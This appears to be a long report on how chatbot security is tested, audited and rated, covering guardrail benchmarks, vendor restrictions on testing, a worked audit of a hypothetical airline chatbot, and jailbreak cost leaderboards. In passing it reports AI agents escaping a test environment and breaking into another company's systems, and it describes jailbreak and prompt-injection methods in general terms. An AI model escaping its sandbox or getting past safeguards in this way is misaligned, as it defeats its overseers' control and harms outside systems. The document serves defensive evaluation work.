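| LangKit, similarity scanner | 21.8% | 9.9% | 45.3% | 14.8% |
| LangKit, canary scanner | 13.0% | 0% | 13.9% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93.9% | 43.8% | 98.9% | 85.9% |

When given only the prompt, Rebuff caught more attacks than any other security tool, but it also flagged two-thirds of the harmless prompts and took about 29 seconds per prompt. Palit and Woods rated Lakera Guard and LLM Guard the best overall. With the instructions added, Lakera Guard missed three in ten attacks and LLM Guard missed more than four in ten. The attacks were fairly simple ones by an outsider with limited skill and computing power, and none was adapted to a particular tool.

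A marketing department could pick a much more flattering number from the same study by quoting accuracy, the share of all prompts that a tool classifies correctly. About 76% of the prompts were malicious, so a tool that blocked everything would have been about 76% accurate. Lakera Guard, the most accurate of the security tools when the instructions were included, scored 74.6%. In *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, a test of nine such products by the consultancy Wavestone, about two-thirds of the prompts were legitimate, so a tool that blocked nothing would have been about two-thirds accurate. Accuracy figures from the two studies therefore can't be compared.

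The mix of prompts also affects one of Palit and Woods's own comparisons. They ran the tools on a public set of 662 prompts and found that detection had improved, perhaps because the attacks were simpler or because some tools had been trained on that set. But about 60% of those prompts were harmless, and LLM Guard's accuracy rose from 67% to 76% even though the share of attacks it caught fell from 60% to 41%.

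Independent researchers make mistakes too. The study reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo missed every handwritten attack once the instructions were added, but also that it caught 98.9% of all attacks in the same test. Handwritten attacks were about a fifth of the total, so the two statements can't both be true. Readers can find the contradiction because the researchers published detailed tables. The study remains good evidence that several tools advertised as protection against prompt injection let many simple attacks through, but the products have probably changed a lot since it was done.

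### Contracts that forbid testing

A vendor can also use its licence to restrict testing. The best-known such dispute in security software was between NSS Labs and CrowdStrike, whose Falcon product detects attacks on computers. TechTarget reported that NSS criticised CrowdStrike as one of many vendors whose licence agreements barred customers from testing products without permission.

CrowdStrike hired NSS in 2016 to test Falcon privately, but ended the arrangement because it thought the tests were poor. It complained, for example, that they had counted legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS then obtained Falcon through a reseller and included it in a public comparison. In a blog post quoted by CyberScoop, CrowdStrike said it had "expressly declined" public testing and called the purchase "a sham transaction".

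CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs on 10 February 2017, days before NSS was due to publish. According to the court's memorandum, *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc* (US District Court for the District of Delaware, 2017), the company wanted to stop NSS from using CrowdStrike's software in any public test and from publishing anything about the company or its technology.

The court refused to block publication of the review. The Register's *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab* (2017) explains that the judge wasn't persuaded that NSS had broken its own contract with CrowdStrike or the reseller's. NSS had tested Falcon from the outside, so its review wouldn't reveal trade secrets. Even if NSS had made mistakes, the judge thought a ban would hurt NSS more than publication would hurt CrowdStrike, which could respond by releasing its own data.

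NSS published the comparison and ranked Falcon 12th of 13 products, according to Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*. The full report cost $2,500. Cylance, which came third, issued a press release about its rating.

Two years later, NSS withdrew the result and apologised. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) quotes NSS's statement that the testing was incomplete and that Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled". The retraction was part of a confidential settlement, so outsiders can't tell how much it reflected a technical review and how much it reflected the need to end the lawsuits. But if the statement is accurate, the rating that buyers had for two years came from a test with the product's main protection switched off. NSS might have avoided the mistake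 with CrowdStrike's cooperation.

A standard from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization offered a partial remedy for such mistakes by requiring testers to notify vendors and publish a detailed plan before starting, so that vendors could point out problems. NSS saw this as a way for vendors to control their testers. In 2018 it sued the organisation and three vendors, including CrowdStrike, under competition law. TechTarget reported that a judge dismissed those claims in August 2019, partly because NSS hadn't shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market, and that NSS dropped the case.

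A chatbot vendor that knows the date and type of attack in advance can tighten a filter for a week. Advance notice would have made GAO's tests less informative, although it might also have made it possible to settle beforehand which accounts and settings to test.

The CrowdStrike ruling gives chatbot testers limited reassurance. It came from one US district court and concerned an emergency request to block publication. NSS had also bought the software through a reseller, whereas someone who opens a chatbot account normally accepts the vendor's terms directly. If those terms forbid bypassing safeguards, testers break them by running the test, even if they harm nobody and report everything they find. The vendor can close their accounts before they have enough results to publish, without having to sue.

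To deal with this, some AI researchers have proposed safe harbours, in which a vendor promises not to take legal action against people who test in good faith, for example by staying out of other users' data and reporting flaws privately before publishing. The promise would need to cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits. It would also need to limit how long testers must wait to publish after reporting a flaw, because a vendor that can delay publication indefinitely can effectively prevent it. Before relying on outside tests, a buyer should check whether the product's current terms allow customers to test it and publish the results.

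### What a vendor's cooperation adds

The strongest argument for commissioned and cooperative tests is that they give testers more access. In July 2025, OpenAI worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built before they attacked the released version. The team found two new security flaws, which they at first thought were useless to attackers. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with an attack on the agent's model and succeeded about half the time. An outsider who didn't understand the system as well might have stopped when the flaws seemed useless.

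Cooperation also allows testing before release, before a flaw can put customers at risk. Rozen and Godoy, in *What we know about US stress tests*, report that the US government added Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft to a programme that gives its scientists access to unreleased models. Developers can share with these testers designs they would never publish, and the testers can give the developers working attacks. GAO's tests, by contrast, took place months after release, and Anthropic was still asking for details in October.

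Outside testers can examine parts of a product that the vendor would prefer not to test. GAO has observed that developers' incentives mainly favour improving performance over addressing security problems such as malicious use. A vendor with these incentives may, even in good faith, commission a test of its best-protected feature. Outside testers also use the product in the same form that customers get.

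An evaluation by outsiders may still go unpublished. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems as part of a NIST programme, with company representatives present. They found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards. The report was never published, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment, so this explanation is unconfirmed, but buyers were left without the report, just as they would have been if a vendor had withheld it.

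Rivals can test each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Each had the skill to find weaknesses and a commercial reason to look for them. Anthropic published findings that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to cooperate with dangerous requests, while OpenAI published findings that Claude was more prone than OpenAI's models to certain jailbreaks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic admitted that its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, particularly in tasks with external tools. Testers often know too little about configuring somebody else's product, and NSS's statement about Falcon describes a similar problem.

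Even a capable and independent tester may have no say in how its findings are used. The UK AI Security Institute's experts got past GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* complains that the public still has "no idea" whether those safeguards are good enough, even though OpenAI was making a version of the model available to everyone. A tester can report how long an attack took even if no one has decided how long the safeguards should hold.

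For most buyers, who controls publication matters more than whether the vendor commissioned the test. A vendor can pay a tester, give it the design documents and receive the results a month early, and still agree in the contract that the tester will publish whatever it finds. That test would be more useful than one by an outsider who took no money from the vendor but didn't know how to configure the product. But if the vendor can withhold the report, the buyer can't tell how many earlier reports it withheld.

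### Audits required by law

A law that requires an audit doesn't necessarily make the audit independent, since the developer may still choose the auditor, pay for the audit and see the findings first. The audit may also leave out chatbot security. If a vendor cites a state measure on AI auditing, such as California's SB 813 and AB 1405 or Illinois's SB 315, a buyer should check whether the measure is in force, whether it applies to that vendor and what it requires an auditor to examine.

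An auditor who checks whether a developer follows its own safety plan does much the same job as an accountant in a SOC 2 examination, and could approve a company whose chatbot is easy to attack. Rules about auditors' qualifications or conflicts of interest would help with concerns about who chose and paid the tester, but they wouldn't require anyone to attack the product. The furniture shop would still need a test of how often a planted review makes its chatbot reveal a customer's address.

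## What an audit must establish

Testers produce results, such as the number of attacks that succeeded. An auditor has to judge whether those results, together with any other evidence, support the vendor's claims. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew 43 requirements for such audits from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. Under these requirements, an auditor should start from a specific claim that names the system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions and the standard for judging the result.

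About 81% of the practitioners' ratings were favourable. Only 8% of the people invited replied, probably the ones most interested in audits, so the list is more useful than the approval figure. Nobody has yet checked whether audits that follow the list reach better conclusions.

An audit of a chatbot product should conclude, roughly, that the product, in a stated configuration and period, resists specified attackers to a measured degree, with a stated uncertainty. Each part of that conclusion needs its own evidence.

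| Part of the conclusion | Evidence the auditor needs |
| --- | --- |
| This product | A list of the surfaces and components in scope, reasons for leaving out the rest, and proof that customers use the same version |
| In this configuration | A record of the model, settings, safeguards, instructions and permissions |
| During this period | Test dates, a log of changes, and a list of changes that would make the conclusion lapse |
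| Resists | A definition of a successful attack, and a judge whose mistakes the auditor has measured |
| These attackers | A threat model, attacks that cover every route in it, and a record of the testers' skill, time and tries |
| To this degree | A success rate with its unit of counting |
| With this uncertainty | The number of independent scenarios, the resulting bound, and whatever the auditor couldn't check |

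A buyer also needs to know how much harm a successful attack would do, how quickly the vendor would notice and fix the weakness, and how often the safeguards turn away honest customers.

### From a claim to a threat model

A hypothetical airline's website has a chatbot called GateHelper. Customers log in and ask it about their flights. The vendor rents a language model from a large developer, connects it to the airline's booking system and promises that "GateHelper cannot reveal another customer's booking".

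The auditor and the vendor first have to agree on what counts as revealing a booking. A name next to a flight number clearly counts, and so does a "yes" when a stranger asks whether Anna Novak is on Friday's flight to Lisbon. A refusal can also reveal her booking, if the chatbot replies that it can't discuss Ms Novak's Friday flight. A definition that counts only leaked booking references would miss all three cases, even though it is precise and easier to apply. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same point with an absurd example, a test that counts any answer containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable.

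The threat model describes an attacker with an ordinary customer account and one booking of his own. He wants either a particular passenger's travel plans or as many passengers' details as he can get. He has read the vendor's public documentation and can send up to 50 messages per scenario, open new chats and upload a document such as a passport scan. The auditor leaves out stolen passwords, dishonest airline staff and break-ins at the vendor's servers, and writes down why.

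The airline lets anyone who enters a surname and a six-character reference open a booking, and both are printed on the boarding pass. An attacker who finds a discarded boarding pass can therefore get the booking from GateHelper without the chatbot breaking the airline's rule. The auditor doesn't count this as a successful attack on the chatbot, but she still reports it because the passenger's booking is exposed whichever part of the service is at fault.

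### Levels of assurance for leading AI companies

The auditor must also decide how much to check herself and how much to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed scheme for this. Auditors would use confidential information to verify the safety and security claims of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, and would state how far others can rely on the result. The scheme has four levels of assurance.

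| Level | Duration | Access, in addition to the level above | What the auditor still takes on trust | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with safeguards on or off, and some internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, safety documents, incident records and interviews with staff | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
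| 3, high | Several years | The inside of every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

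At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, she might add that she repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all leading systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible and describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

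To protect auditors' independence, the proposal bars lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and prohibits payment that depends on the result. Auditing firms should also avoid relying heavily on one client, and people who move between auditing and industry should wait before working on related audits. The proposal calls for research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the audited company.

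Every report would have the same main parts: scope and exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company could correct factual errors in a draft. It could publish a summary instead of the full report if the auditor attested that the summary was fair. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it.

Some of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as Apollo Research, and would benefit if more companies bought audits. But current practice does fall well short of the proposal. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the outside investigation that followed when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were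 limited to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigation covered one incident and wasn't a full audit, but even a level 1 audit would normally take several weeks.

### What carries over to a small vendor

The proposal leaves out companies that only build on other developers' models, as GateHelper's vendor does, and much of it is irrelevant to them. The vendor has no training data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to inspect and no large computing centre whose use an auditor could track, and it may not have $300,000.

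The reporting rules are easy to apply to a small vendor, whose auditor can also state her level of assurance, list her assumptions and say which changes would invalidate her conclusion. The proposal's warnings about misleading scope apply too, because a company may submit its best-behaved system for audit and leave a riskier one unexamined. GateHelper's vendor, for example, might have a second version with different tools in the airline's mobile app.

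Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. How much this matters for GateHelper depends on what protects the bookings. If the booking system blocks access to other customers' records, the claim would largely hold even if the model were quite bad at resisting attacks. If the only protection is an instruction to the model to keep bookings private, the claim depends on a model that neither the vendor nor the auditor can examine.

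Owotogbe and colleagues address this situation more practically. They require the auditor to identify the outside models and services a product relies on, work out what would happen if these failed or changed, and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. They added this requirement after two practitioners pointed out that it was missing, so the other respondents never rated it. It may be the most important item on the list for vendors that rent their models.

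### What outsiders can find out

An auditor has black-box access if she can only use the product and see its answers. With white-box access, she can also look inside the model. She may also get related documents and records, such as source code, logs and the company's own test results.

Goyal and colleagues ran three experiments on how much an auditor's access to a model matters. In one, a simulated auditor had to detect a dishonest developer who sometimes reported a model's answer to a different question from the one asked. The models were 1,500 small programs that gave yes-or-no answers. An auditor who saw only those answers did no better than chance, however many questions she asked. An auditor who could see inside the models did considerably better.

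A chatbot's written answers contain more information than a yes or no, so outsiders may do better with real products. In the second experiment, the auditor had to detect lies by four large language models. Detectors trained on 3,000 conversations without access to the model's internals did almost as well as detectors trained on 100 conversations with access to one internal layer. Even with full access, detectors scored only 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, compared with 0.99 on the kind they had, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

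The third experiment measured how differently a model treated two groups of people. Asking more questions helped the auditor much more than deeper access did, because the model's answers contained everything needed. Measuring an attack success rate is similar, because a leaked booking shows up in what GateHelper writes or does. The auditor can therefore improve her estimate by making more attempts from outside.

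When checking that the vendor has supplied the genuine product, the auditor must consider that the vendor might be dishonest. She can guard against a special test version by repeating some attacks through ordinary customer accounts that the vendor doesn't know are hers. She needs records or code to answer many other questions.

| Question about GateHelper | What outside access can establish | What else the auditor needs |
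| --- | --- | --- |
| Can a customer get someone else's booking? | One reproducible success proves it, while failures only limit the likely rate | Nothing more to prove a leak |
| Do customers get the version she tested? | Whether the two behave alike | Configuration and release records |
| Does the booking system block other customers' records? | Very little, because the model may refuse before the system has to | Access rules, source code and direct requests to the system |
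| Has GateHelper already leaked bookings? | Almost nothing | Logs of past lookups |
| Would the vendor notice an attack? | Only visible reactions, such as a blocked account | Alerts and incident records |

The vendor can't supply all of this. It knows GateHelper's instructions and filters, but the airline controls the booking system and another company made the model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that nobody has a complete view of a complex AI system. Internal teams have the deepest access, while outsiders often see behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests.

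### Prepared attacks, then skilled testers

The airline creates bookings for invented passengers so that the tests put nobody's real data at risk. Each booking contains details that appear nowhere else, like HD Moore's decoy credentials, and a program can search GateHelper's answers for those details.

The auditor begins with a static test because it costs little, and free tools for it already exist. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) presents an open-source framework with an automated jailbreak test of 25 cases, and it found all nine models tested vulnerable to some degree. If all 25 jailbreak attempts failed against another model, and the cases were independent, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate would still be 11%.

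Their automated judge was right 92% of the time. If it were wrong equally often about failed attacks, it would report about 24 leaks in 300 scenarios that had none, so a person needs to read every conversation it flags. GateHelper's search program would miss the plain "yes" about Anna Novak, so the auditor also has people read a sample of the conversations the program passed.

In the example, the auditor runs 400 prepared attacks on GateHelper 3.1. In three of them, the chatbot confirms that a named person is on a flight. The vendor fixes this in six days and releases version 3.2. All 400 attacks now fail, but that is weak evidence of security because the vendor has seen the three that worked.

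Six experienced testers then attack version 3.2 in 300 new scenarios. They have up to an hour for each and can revise their attacks as they go. None of them gets another passenger's details. When the auditor switches off GateHelper's safeguards on a separate copy, the testers succeed in 19 of 30 scenarios, so they are capable of finding a leak.

If no attack succeeds in 300 independent scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1%. To count as independent, the scenarios must differ in substance, for example in the passenger, the information sought and the surface the attacker enters through.

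If the vendor wanted to advertise a limit of 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 independent scenarios without a successful attack. At $100 an hour, the testers' time would cost up to $300,000 instead of $30,000.

The vendor also must not keep ordering new tests until one shows no leaks. A product with a true leak rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 scenarios without a leak. If it took the test five times without improving, it would have a 22% chance of getting through at least once without a leak. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and success criteria before they see any results. The auditor of GateHelper should also report the failures of version 3.1.

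### The permissions behind the chatbot

GateHelper's lookup tool could work in two ways. The vendor might give the chatbot a master account that can open any booking and instruct the model to open only the customer's own. Or the tool might pass the customer's login to the booking system, which then refuses requests for anyone else's record. A customer who makes only ordinary requests would see no difference.

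The auditor assumes that an attacker has taken complete control of the model. She logs in as an invented passenger and requests other passengers' records directly from the booking system, bypassing the chat window. She also reads the code that handles these requests, looking for any case in which it would release another passenger's records.

If the system refuses, this is much stronger evidence than another few hundred failed attacks, because neither clever wording in the chat nor a new model can weaken the rule. If the chatbot used a master account instead, the vendor's claim would rest mostly on the 300 scenarios, and the model maker's next update could make them irrelevant.

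In the example, the lookup tool passes on the customer's login, and the system refuses every request for another customer's record. But the code for a second tool, which rebooks cancelled flights, contains an exception that shows a customer the names and phone numbers of everyone in the same group reservation. None of the testers found this, because the threat model gave each attacker a booking for one person.

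The exception also shows how the auditor can describe the remaining harm. A customer could learn a fellow group member's phone number, but he couldn't use this tool to collect bookings from the whole airline, which a master account would have allowed.

### Honest customers turned away

An auditor must report wrongful refusals alongside the attack success rate, because a chatbot that refuses every request has a success rate of zero but is useless. Owotogbe and colleagues list usability among the qualities that defenses can reduce, and want auditors to document such trade-offs. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreak studies equate refusal with safety, though researchers increasingly question this.

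The auditor writes 400 honest requests for GateHelper. Some are routine. Others look a little like attacks, such as a mother asking about her daughter's seat on their joint booking, or a customer whose surname has changed since he booked. Version 3.1 wrongly refused nine of the requests, and version 3.2 wrongly refuses 22, or 5.5%. The repair that stopped GateHelper from confirming passengers' names apparently also made it refuse honest people more often.

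The airline has to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile. If the 5.5% rate held across 10,000 requests a day, GateHelper would turn away 550 customers. The true number is probably lower because the auditor chose many difficult requests. A random sample from the airline's logs would give a better estimate.

The auditor must use the same configuration for honest and hostile requests. Otherwise the vendor could set a filter to its strictest level for the attacks and relax it for customers. Mixing the two kinds of request makes this harder.

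### Noticing and repairing a leak

Some attacks will eventually succeed against almost any chatbot, so the auditor also tests how the vendor responds. She doesn't tell its monitoring staff when the testers will start. The staff notice the attacks after nine days, by which time a real attacker might have finished. The vendor took six days to repair version 3.1, which is more encouraging, although it knew that an auditor was waiting.

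The auditor can use logs to find out what has already happened, which no number of outside attacks could reveal. She searches the past 90 days for occasions when a tool displayed details from someone else's booking and finds 212, all involving the rebooking tool and group reservations.

A vendor can keep its promise to store no conversations and still have logs to search, because it can record which account opened which booking without keeping what the customer wrote.

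### The written finding

After all this, the auditor might write:

> From 5 to 30 October 2026, we tested GateHelper 3.2 on the airline's website, with booking lookup and rebooking switched on. Six experienced testers, each posing as a customer with one booking, tried to obtain other passengers' details in 300 independent scenarios, with up to 50 messages and one hour for each. None succeeded. With 95% confidence, testers like these would succeed in at most 1% of such scenarios. The booking lookup refused all direct requests for other customers' records, but the rebooking tool shows customers the names and phone numbers of others in the same group reservation. GateHelper wrongly refused 22 of 400 honest requests. The vendor took nine days to notice our attacks. An earlier version, 3.1, confirmed passengers' names in three of 400 prepared attacks, a flaw the vendor fixed before the main test.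 We did not test stolen or staff accounts, the mobile app, or the model maker's systems. Anyone with a passenger's surname and booking reference can open that booking. This finding expires when the model, tools, permissions or filters change, or on 30 April 2027, whichever comes first.

The finding doesn't support the claim that GateHelper "cannot" reveal another customer's booking, and the group reservations contradict it. The vendor could fix the rebooking tool and ask the auditor to check it again, or narrow the claim to the lookup tool, for which it has good evidence.

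### Cost, ageing and secrecy

Even $30,000 for testers may be a lot for a small company, so vendors can object that such audits cost too much. One way to reduce the cost is to share it. A vendor often serves many businesses, which could split the cost of auditing the common parts. Each business would then pay in full only for the check of its own permissions and instructions. The vendor can also buy a smaller audit if the auditor claims less. The table shows what the auditor could claim if no attack succeeded, assuming a rate of $100 an hour.

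| Work done | Approximate cost | What the auditor could assert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two days of direct requests and reading code | $1,600 | The booking lookup refuses other customers' records, whatever the model does |
| 30 independent scenarios | $3,000 | Testers like these would succeed in no more than about 10% of such scenarios |
| 300 independent scenarios | $30,000 | No more than about 1% |
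| 3,000 independent scenarios | $300,000 | No more than about 0.1% |

Another objection is that chatbots change too fast for audits to be worthwhile. Brundage and colleagues accept that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings lapse automatically after important changes, with yearly or half-yearly reviews for slow-moving matters and automated monitoring for fast-moving ones. They admit that there is no agreement yet on which changes are important enough to make a finding lapse.

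The objection applies more to the 1% bound in the GateHelper audit than to the access rule in the booking system. The bound could be out of date as soon as the model changes, while the access rule may stay the same for years, and the auditor can recheck it in an hour.

Publishing an audit could also teach attackers what works. GAO withheld its prompts because it feared that others might reproduce its experiments, IBTimes UK reports. An auditor can publish the threat model, the testers' effort and the results without the text of any attack. The auditor should give working attacks to the vendor and set a date for publishing the weakness, even if the vendor hasn't fixed it by then.

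Secrecy makes a finding harder to check, which was one of Anthropic's complaints about GAO. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor with access to the full report should be able to repeat the main steps. They also want companies to promise not to train their models on an auditor's test material. The vendor can publish exactly how the access rule in GateHelper's booking system works, because an attacker who knows the rule still can't open another customer's record through the lookup tool.

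If GateHelper's vendor had only $5,000, it could afford the permissions check and 30 scenarios. An airline that mainly fears the theft of thousands of bookings would get much of the assurance it needs from the permissions check. The airline would learn much less about whether a stalker could find another way to get the chatbot to confirm one passenger's flight, because even if all 30 attacks failed, the true success rate could be nearly 10%.

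## Turning test results into a rating

An airline choosing between 20 chatbot vendors is unlikely to read 20 findings as long as GateHelper's. A rating shortens a finding to a grade or a score. To produce one, somebody has to make four decisions that the finding leaves open:

- A scale sets out the possible results, such as grades from A to D.
- Thresholds separate the grades. An A might require a success rate of no more than 1%.
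- A combining rule turns several results into one. GateHelper's booking lookup held firm, but its rebooking tool showed customers other people's phone numbers, and the rule determines whether that costs the whole product its A.
- A period of validity limits how long the grade lasts.

Rating thresholds based on the observed failure rate can reward small tests. A product that fails in 5% of scenarios has a 21% chance of getting through 30 of them without a failure, but practically no chance of getting through 300. A vendor with a mediocre product therefore has an incentive to order the smallest test allowed. A rating body can remove this incentive by applying the threshold to the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A product with no failures in 300 scenarios would then earn an A, but 30 scenarios without a failure would not be enough, because the upper bound would still be about 10%.

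### How an average hides a weak surface

In this invented example, testers planted instructions in four kinds of content that office assistants read. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Product | Web pages | Uploaded files | Calendar invitations | Email | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant A | 1% | 2% | 1% | 24% | 7% |
| Assistant B | 9% | 10% | 8% | 5% | 8% |
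| Assistant C | 12% | 11% | 10% | 7% | 10% |

Assistant A has the best average, but it is the worst of the three for a company that only wants email summaries. On that task, attacks succeed against it almost five times as often as against Assistant B.

Real averages can mislead in the same way. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists average scores from Stanford University's safety tests, on a scale where 1 is best. Grok-4 averaged 0.84 despite scoring only 0.40 on HarmBench, because it scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on the other four tests, one of which measures social bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.91 with a HarmBench score of 0.65.

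A rating body could rate each assistant on its worst surface instead of its average. Assistant A would then come last, which suits the email buyer but is unfair to A for a buyer who won't connect email. This rule also penalises assistants that are tested more thoroughly, because the worst of ten measurements will usually look worse than the worst of three. Another option is to weight each surface by how much the buyer uses it, but then every buyer needs a different rating.

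### Safes and smart cards

Other industries have graded resistance to attack for decades, and two of their methods start from the attacker's effort.

UL, an American testing company, grades safes under its standard UL 687. Testers attack a safe with a specified set of tools. They win if they open the door or, for the lower grades, cut a hole of six square inches. The clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe, so a pause to change a drill bit doesn't count. These are some of the grades:

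| Grade | Working time the safe must withstand | Tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TL-15 | 15 minutes | Hand tools, lock picks and portable power tools |
| TL-30 | 30 minutes | The same, plus cutting wheels and power saws |
| TRTL-30 | 30 minutes | The same, plus cutting torches |
| TXTL-60 | 60 minutes | The same, plus explosives |

TL-15 and TL-30 cover only the door and front face. The suffix "x6", as in TL-30x6, means that testers attacked all six sides. A jeweller can therefore learn from the label how long the safe lasts, against which tools and on which surfaces, and compare that time with how quickly her alarm company sends a guard.

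Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, evaluators assign points for what an attacker needs for a successful attack and add them up. The table gives a selection from the general method.

| What the attacker needs | No points | Some points | Most points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 | Over six months: 19 |
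| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 | Several kinds of expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 | Critical secrets: 11 |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Several custom-built kinds: 9 |

An attack that scores up to 9 points requires only "basic" attack potential. The requirement rises to "enhanced-basic" at 10 points, "moderate" at 14, "high" at 20 and "beyond high" at 25. The easiest attack determines the result, so a product resists basic attackers only if every practical attack on it scores at least 10 points.

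Chatbots would do badly on this scale. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed over seven hours to jailbreak the better-defended of the two systems it compared. An attack by one expert working for less than a day with public information, an ordinary account and a laptop scores 6 points. Anyone could have copied the ten-minute attack on the older system, so it scores 0. Both systems fall below the lowest passing level even though one was much harder to break, so a scale for chatbots would need finer steps at the bottom.

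### Attacks that cost nothing to copy

A single figure for effort is much less informative about chatbots than about safes. Someone who has found a jailbreak may only need to paste some text to use it again, whereas a burglar who has opened one TL-30 safe still has to bring his tools to the next one and work for another half hour.

The Common Criteria method for smart cards partly solves this problem. Evaluators score the effort of working out an attack separately from the effort of repeating it once somebody has written down the steps. But they then add the two scores, so a high score for discovery can make up for a low score for repetition.

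The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes a similar distinction in a draft framework for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores each jailbreak from zero to three on ease of discovery and, separately, on ease of deployment. Two further scores cover how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers could already do and how many kinds of attack it helps with. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Because the framework rates individual jailbreaks, a buyer would still need a way to turn those scores into a product grade.

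The nearest thing to a UL grade for chatbots is the cost of breaking them. The research non-profit FAR.AI built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques and calculated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with it, defined as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that $58 was enough to break Grok 4.5 in every field tested, and $24 was enough for hacking alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

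FAR.AI fairly calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". These prices assume an attacker who makes little effort beyond running the toolkit. For some models, expert help multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. The prices also cover only discovering a jailbreak, not reusing it.

Two parts of the older methods transfer best, naming the attacker's tools and basing the grade on the easiest attack. Working time transfers less well because it measures protection only until the first attacker shares his method. After that, customers depend on how fast the vendor notices and repairs the weakness. A chatbot rating could give both times, such as "two expert days to break, six days to repair". In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, replayed attacks usually worked on the same model but rarely on a different one, so a shared jailbreak may endanger every customer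 of one product but few customers of its rivals.

### Three schemes in use

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, grades resistance to jailbreaks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies AI agents under a standard called AIUC-1. Cisco runs a public leaderboard of language models.

| | MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark | AIUC-1 | Cisco LLM Security Leaderboard |
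| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is tested | Models, with single text prompts | Agents and the company's controls | Bare models, with single prompts and conversations |
| Who tests | MLCommons | Authorised auditors | Cisco |
| Result | Five grades, mostly relative to a reference system | Certified or not | A score out of 100% and four grades |
| Retesting | With new releases | Technical tests at least quarterly, full audit yearly | As Cisco adds models and attacks |
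| Who pays | The consortium and its sponsors | The company seeking the certificate | Cisco |
| Main omissions | Prompt injection, conversations, tools | A published degree of resistance | Product safeguards, connected data and tools |

#### MLCommons

The latest version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. The testers sent each model 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of answers that broke the rules rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Results varied widely by category. For violent crime the share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while for sexual content it fell slightly.

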